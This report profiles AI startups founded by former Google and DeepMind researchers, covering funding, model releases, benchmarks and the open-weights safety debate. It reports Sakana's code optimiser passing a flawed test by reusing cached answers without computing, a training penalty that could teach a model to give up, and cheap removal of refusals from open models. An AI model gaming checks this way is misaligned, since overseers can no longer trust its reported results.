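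Reflection's first product was Asimov, an agent that used other companies' models to answer engineers' questions about their company's code. In October 2025 Reflection announced that it would train a large open-weight model. Laskin told TechCrunch that DeepSeek and other Chinese models had been a wake-up call, because the world would build on foreign AI if no American company offered an alternative. Businesses and governments wary of Chinese models also had few other good models to download.

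Investors put $2 billion into Reflection that month at a valuation of $8 billion, including about $800 million from Nvidia, according to Particle News. By April 2026 its valuation was $25 billion, although it still had not released a model. In May it agreed to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026).

Much of the money pays for computing. Reflection signed a $6.3 billion contract with SpaceX in June and a $1 billion contract with the cloud company Nebius in July. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts the SpaceX bill at about $150 million a month. At that rate, the full contract would last three and a half years. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, so Reflection may not end up paying the full $6.3 billion.

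### Beam and its Chinese competitors

Reflection missed its early 2026 target and released the weights of its model, Beam, on October 16. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. According to *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026), Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 for each parameter used per token. The Chinchilla rule was not designed for mixtures of experts, but the ratio shows how much data developers now use to make a model cheap to run.

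The reinforcement learning that followed used 10,500 chips for four weeks, compared with 6,144 for a little under four weeks in the previous stage. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks and lost reward for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that the model "will just learn to not solve the task" if a team applies this penalty carelessly, because giving up takes fewer tokens than doing the work. He said a very large amount of training overcame this.

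Beam has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reflection also published recipes for customising the model, though it had planned to keep its training methods private.

Reflection said that Beam matched GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on reasoning tests while using a quarter to a third as much computing. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 in August. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Reflection reported 80.1% for Beam and 88.3% for Kimi K3.

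The gap is wider on harder tests. The table shows results that Mistral published when it released the Large 4 weights on October 29.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | FrontierCode 2.0 (code quality) | Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 41% | 19.7% | 51% |
| Beam | 3% | 2.9% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 40% | 17.8% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 21% | 17.3% | 41% |
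| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 31% | 19.3% | 57% |

Outside firms designed these tests, but Mistral, which competes with Reflection, chose them. The results suggest that Beam is well behind and Mistral is level with the best Chinese models at coding. Mistral's lead was likely to be short, as Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by November 4. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored 46% on FrontierCode.

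### Reka

Dani Yogatama left DeepMind in 2022 and founded Reka with researchers from DeepMind, Google Brain and Meta, including Yi Tay. The company raised $58 million in 2023 to build models that businesses could use with images, video and sound as well as text. Its largest model, Reka Core, came out in April 2024 as a paid service.

Tay described the work in a 2024 blog post, *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*. He had taken reliable computing for granted at Google, but at Reka he found that the quality of rented chips varied enormously between suppliers and that some clusters failed every few hours. He returned to Google DeepMind in late 2024, after about a year and a half at the company.

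The data company Snowflake discussed buying Reka for more than $1 billion in 2024, Bloomberg reported, but the talks ended without a deal. In March 2025, Reka released the weights of Reka Flash 3, a reasoning model with 21 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. That July, Nvidia and Snowflake joined a $110 million round that valued Reka at over $1 billion. Reka's two rounds together would cover little more than a month of Reflection's SpaceX bill, which helps explain why Reka has concentrated on smaller models.

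### Adept and Essential AI

Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who co-wrote the transformer paper, founded Adept with David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI and Google. Adept built models that could use ordinary software, such as by clicking and typing in a web browser. Vaswani and Parmar left in late 2022, before Adept raised $350 million and long before Amazon licensed its technology and hired some of its staff.

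They started Essential AI in 2023 and raised about $65 million from investors including Google, Nvidia and AMD. They first planned to sell businesses software that would automate repetitive work, but the company later turned to open research. Most open-weight developers keep their training data private, but in June 2025 Essential AI released Essential-Web, a collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text with labels that help developers select what they need.

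Essential's first open-weight model, Rnj-1, followed in December 2025. It has about 8 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 8.4 trillion tokens, again about 1,000 per parameter. Training took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations by the 6 × N × D formula, about two-thirds of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. A small company could therefore still afford to train a useful model, but not one that could compete with the largest models.

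Parmar had moved to Anthropic by early 2025. Vaswani's move to Nvidia in 2026 left Essential without either founder.

### The safety argument over open weights

The main objection to open weights is that a developer cannot recall them. A company that runs its own model can block a dangerous user, fix a weakness or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with copies that people have downloaded. Users can also train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported doing this to Meta's Llama 2 13B for less than $200.

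Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 97% of malicious requests about hacking, more than any other open model it tested, but that figure applies only to the unmodified model. Mistral also warned that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and promised to strengthen the model's safeguards over the following months. These improvements will reach people running their own copies only if they download a new version, as Cornelißen points out, and attackers have no reason to do that.

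Mensch argues that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine and test it. He told Gil that existential risk was "ill defined" and had little scientific evidence behind it. He said evidence was also lacking that language models would help people make biological weapons. He wanted regulators to focus on whether companies could control and evaluate their products. The final AI Act exempted free and open-source models from some requirements, unless they posed a "systemic risk".

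He also told Gil that "generating text is never an enabler of very harmful behavior". Mistral's warning about Large 4 now contradicts this, since code is text. The company's better argument is that defenders need these abilities too. Engineers often have to show that an attack would work before they can fix a security flaw, and several closed models refuse to help with this.

In September 2026, after OpenAI cancelled a model over safety concerns and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He accepted that AI agents could do unexpected things, but said companies should monitor and contain them. Mistral had no plans to slow down. A company that monitors its own agents is still not protected from agents that others run on their own copies of the model.

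Laskin focuses more on who controls AI, arguing that people can own it only if it is open. Reflection adds in its mission statement that open systems are safer because more researchers can find their weaknesses and improve their safeguards. Reflection tested Beam for dangerous behaviour before releasing it, and published tools that measure how customisation affects its safeguards. These tools help careful developers but cannot stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

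Both companies can also point out that capable Chinese models are already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Large 4 may add little marginal risk, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the Cyber Index. The same reasoning could not justify releasing the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, a choice Mistral and Reflection will face if they overtake their Chinese competitors.

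## Sakana, H, Ideogram, Isomorphic and the 2026 startups: pursuing a chosen line of research

Other founders left Google to pursue a particular technical idea. Sakana AI looks for alternatives to building ever-larger models, H builds agents that operate software, and Ideogram generates images with legible text. Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop each raised more than $1 billion in 2026 to develop their founders' research. Isomorphic Labs has pursued its founder's idea within Alphabet.

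### Why Jones and Ha started Sakana

Llion Jones was the last of the transformer paper's authors to leave Google. In 2023 he said that Google's size, rather than its managers, had created so much bureaucracy that he felt he couldn't get anything done. He said he spent his days trying to get access to data and computing.

At a TED AI conference in October 2025, Jones also said he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and would spend much less time on them. He argued that the amount of money going into AI had narrowed research, because investors want quick returns and researchers rush to publish before rivals with the same idea. Before 2017, researchers spent years refining an older design, the recurrent network, and the transformer made much of that work obsolete. Jones thinks the same could happen to current work on transformers.

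David Ha worked as a trader at Goldman Sachs in Japan before he joined Google Brain, where he led research in Tokyo. He moved to Stability AI in 2022 and left the following year to found Sakana with Jones and Ren Ito. At Google he had studied how groups of simple units can solve problems together. The company's name, Japanese for "fish", refers to a school of fish moving as one.

### Merging models by evolutionary search

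Sakana's first major result, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba and colleagues, 2024), combined existing models instead of training a new one. The team wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They took one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at maths, all adapted from Mistral 7B. Because the three had the same ancestor, their parameters corresponded, and the team could mix them. With one Japanese and one maths model, the simplest version is:

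**merged = base + a × (Japanese − base) + b × (maths − base)**

Here "base" is a parameter in Mistral 7B, and a and b control how much of each model's later training to keep. The best values can differ from layer to layer, so there are too many combinations to try by hand. Sakana searched for them in four steps:

1. Generate a batch of recipes, each a list of mixing values.
2. Merge the models according to each recipe and test the results on maths problems.
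3. Keep the best recipes and generate new ones close to them.
4. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

The merged model solved 52% of a separate set of Japanese maths problems, compared with 10% for the Japanese model and 18% and 30% for the maths models. A second search, which also routed text through layers from different models, raised this to 55%. The test only counted answers with reasoning in Japanese, which lowered the maths models' scores. Even so, the merged model combined Japanese and maths skills without the cost of ordinary training. The method still depends on other developers to train good models and release their weights.

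### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 Sakana and academic colleagues released the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out machine-learning research. It works as follows:

1. **Idea.** A model proposes experiments based on some starting code and searches a database of papers to check whether each idea is new.
2. **Experiment.** A coding assistant changes the code, runs it, fixes errors and uses the results to plan the next run.
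3. **Paper.** The system draws graphs, finds references and writes up the results.
4. **Review.** Another model scores the paper using a conference's guidelines, and the system can use the comments in later work.

Sakana estimated that each paper cost less than $15 to produce. A second version of the system, in 2025, no longer needed starting code written by people and explored several branches of experiments at once. Sakana chose three of the system's papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed.

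Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. It also found mistakes, such as crediting a famous 1997 network design to a 2016 textbook. Joeran Beel and colleagues (2025) independently tested the first version and found that 5 of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also described well-known ideas as new. Better language models should reduce the coding errors, but judging whether an idea is new and worthwhile is harder to automate.

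### The optimiser that exploited its own test

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrote the small programs that perform calculations on Nvidia chips. Sakana said the new programs often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Users quickly found that one program, reported to be 150 times faster, was actually about three times slower.

The test was flawed because it ran the standard code first, which left the correct answer in the chip's memory. A new program could then use the same memory for its output and pass without doing the calculation. The search kept the programs that scored best, so it favoured those that exploited this flaw. Sakana apologised, strengthened the test and revised its claims.

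Sakana's best-known systems still run on transformers, despite Jones's complaints. Its main alternative, the Continuous Thought Machine (2025), uses the timing of activity between artificial neurons, but it has not replaced transformers. Sakana builds AI for Japanese companies, including the bank MUFG. It raised about $135 million in November 2025 at a valuation of about $2.65 billion, and Google invested in January 2026.

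### H and agents that operate software

Laurent Sifre worked on AlphaGo and the Chinchilla study at DeepMind before he co-founded H in Paris. The company's stated goal was AGI that would make workers more productive, starting with agents that use software through its ordinary buttons and menus. Such agents can operate old programs that have no interface for other software.

H raised $220 million in May 2024. Three months later Daan Wierstra, Karl Tuyls and Julien Perolat left over what the company called operational differences. Sifre was then the only remaining co-founder from DeepMind. In 2025 Gautier Cloix, who had run Palantir's French business, succeeded Charles Kantor, the first chief executive.

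H's web agent, Surfer-H, uses three models. One looks at a screenshot and chooses the next action, another finds where to click, and a third checks the final answer. In June 2025 H reported that the agent completed 92% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on real websites, at about 13 cents a task. The low cost matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell agents that can operate a computer. H also released the weights of the models behind Surfer-H.

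### Ideogram and legible text

Ideogram's four founders all co-wrote the 2022 paper on Imagen, Google's image model. Imagen starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt, until an image appears. Google did not release the code or a public demonstration. The paper cited the risk of misuse and the pornography, racist language and harmful stereotypes in the training data, much of which was collected from the web.

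The founders left that year and opened Ideogram to the public in August 2023. They said they wanted to help people be more creative. They had also found a weakness to work on in image models, which at the time usually produced misspelled or meaningless text.

Three of them had helped to explain why in another Google paper, *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu and colleagues, 2022). Most image models received a prompt as whole words or parts of words, so they had little information about spelling. Models that also received the individual letters were over 30 percentage points more accurate on rare words.

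Ideogram's model could put legible text in images, which made it useful for posters, logos and advertisements. The company reported that its first full version, released in February 2024, made about half as many text errors as rival models. Ideogram raised $80 million that month, after a seed round of $16.5 million. By the end of 2025, image models from OpenAI and Google could also write legible text, so Ideogram had lost much of its original advantage.

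### Isomorphic Labs and drug design inside Alphabet

Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with the methods behind AlphaFold. Because he set it up inside Alphabet, he had money, computing power and DeepMind's research from the start. He ran both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He remained Isomorphic's chief executive, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). He told staff that he would put more time into Isomorphic because improving human health should be AI's most important use.

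Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does, so chemists need to know whether and where a molecule will fit a protein. AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic and DeepMind published in 2024, predicts this by starting with randomly placed atoms and moving them in steps towards a likely arrangement, much as Imagen turns noise into a picture. It placed the molecule correctly in about 76% of cases on a standard test. Vina, an older program, did so in about 52%, even though it started with the protein's true structure.

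Besides fitting its target well, a drug must reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough and not cause serious harm. Isomorphic uses other models to predict some of these properties, and chemists test the most promising molecules in the laboratory.

Isomorphic signed research deals with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024, worth up to nearly $3 billion if the projects succeed. In 2025 it raised $600 million, its first funding from outside investors. Hassabis first hoped to begin human trials of its drugs by the end of 2025, then moved the target to the end of 2026. In August 2026 he described "extremely rapid and promising progress" in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, written with Pichai, but did not name a drug in trials. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, so the first trial will be an early test of Isomorphic's approach.

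### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

David Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees and played a leading part in AlphaGo. He left in January 2026 after a sabbatical. Kahn (2026) reports in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver told friends he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI". He considers superintelligence the biggest of these.

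Silver thinks large language models depend too much on what people already know. The models learn first from human writing and then, in part, from people's ratings of their answers. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert commentators but helped it win the game. If people had rated its moves, AlphaGo might have learned not to play it.

Ineffable plans to rely instead on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the results of their own actions. Silver's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go this way, given the rules but no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

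Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can play millions of games and always determine the winner. Most real tasks take longer and have no perfect measure of success. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton propose using measurements from the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, and letting users influence which measurements count. Sakana's code optimiser illustrates the risk that a system could improve a measurement without doing what its designers wanted. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted alone for long periods.

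Language model developers have already adopted part of Silver's approach, as Reflection did when training Beam. The remaining disagreement is whether a system should start with human writing, which gives it much useful knowledge, or discover that knowledge itself.

In April 2026, Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in Europe's largest seed round. In September, it added six people it calls co-founders, four of them from Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). One of the six, Junhyuk Oh, had used AI to discover new reinforcement learning methods, which suggests that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research.

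### Discovery Loop and automated experiments

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years and founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Ghemawat had built much of the software that lets Google spread work across thousands of computers. Le was an early member of Google Brain, and Vinyals helped lead Gemini.

Dean told the *New York Times* that a company that was not publicly traded could make choices that were not purely in its financial interest. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must consider not only profit but also its stated public purpose, which is to speed up science and engineering.

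Discovery Loop's agents propose an experiment, run it, evaluate the result and use it to choose the next one, repeating this thousands of times, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*. The method is close to the AI Scientist's, but the aim is a better system instead of a paper. The company is starting with machine-learning research, where experiments need only computers, and is using the agents to improve its own models. In *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop*, by Jacobs and Dean, Dean argues that the approach could later help with problems in many other fields. Experiments in chemistry or medicine would be slower, because they also need laboratories or patients.

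Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round* that by December the company had 43 staff and had closed a $1.2 billion seed round. It had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, about 40 a day since its launch, but Dean did not report how many produced an improvement. He also wrote that staff were at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but did not explain how he measured this. Without reliable tests of its agents' work, the company could repeat Sakana's mistake on a larger scale.

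Google DeepMind researchers also recently founded Emulate, Metis Reasoning and Hiverge. Emulate builds simulated worlds and was discussing a funding round of up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Metis Reasoning keeps an AI system's knowledge separate from its reasoning so that people can check both (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). Hiverge searches for better algorithms and raised $40 million in December (Dina, 2026, *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*).

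### Google as investor and supplier

Google has kept a financial interest in some of these companies. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop's seed round, and Google is supplying the startup's computing for at least the first year. The two companies also plan to work together on machine learning software. Ineffable agreed in July 2026 to use Google Cloud.

These arrangements let Google benefit if its former researchers succeed. It owns shares in Discovery Loop, and startups that rent its computers pay it even if their research fails. The arrangements cost Google much less than the Character.AI deal but give it less control. Dean and Silver no longer work on Gemini, and their companies could become competitors.

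### Do the departures show a struggling lab?

Google announced Dean's departure and Hassabis's new role on the same day, two months after Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%. Peter J. Liu, a former Google researcher, predicted that more people would leave. Rohan Anil, who had left Google and co-founded the startup Core Automation, wrote that it was "so over" for Google. Axios quotes both in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

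*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) makes the more detailed case, based on accounts from three current employees and one former employee. Google's planned flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates, and engineers blamed the company for neglecting coding. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Employees attributed the departures to frustration at being behind, large offers from rivals and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public.

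Google replied that researchers often move between companies and that the two announcements were not connected. It accepted that it needed to improve at coding, but denied that power was moving from London to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. However, Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in California and reports to Pichai without the title of chief executive, which some engineers saw as a further loss of independence.

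Google's models improved quickly that autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's September model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general ability index. A month later, Google's next model took first place and came second on coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that by mid-November Google was third, behind newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although it had released four models in seven weeks.

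These results contradict the prediction that Google was finished, but they do not show that it can manage without the people who left. Google had begun training Gemini 4 before Dean and Vinyals announced their departure, so their work probably contributed to the new models. The models that Google starts under Kavukcuoglu will be a better test.

Silver left soon after Gemini 3 had overtaken its rivals in late 2025, so the story of decline does not explain his departure well. He objected to the whole field's reliance on language models, and a more successful Gemini would not have resolved that objection.
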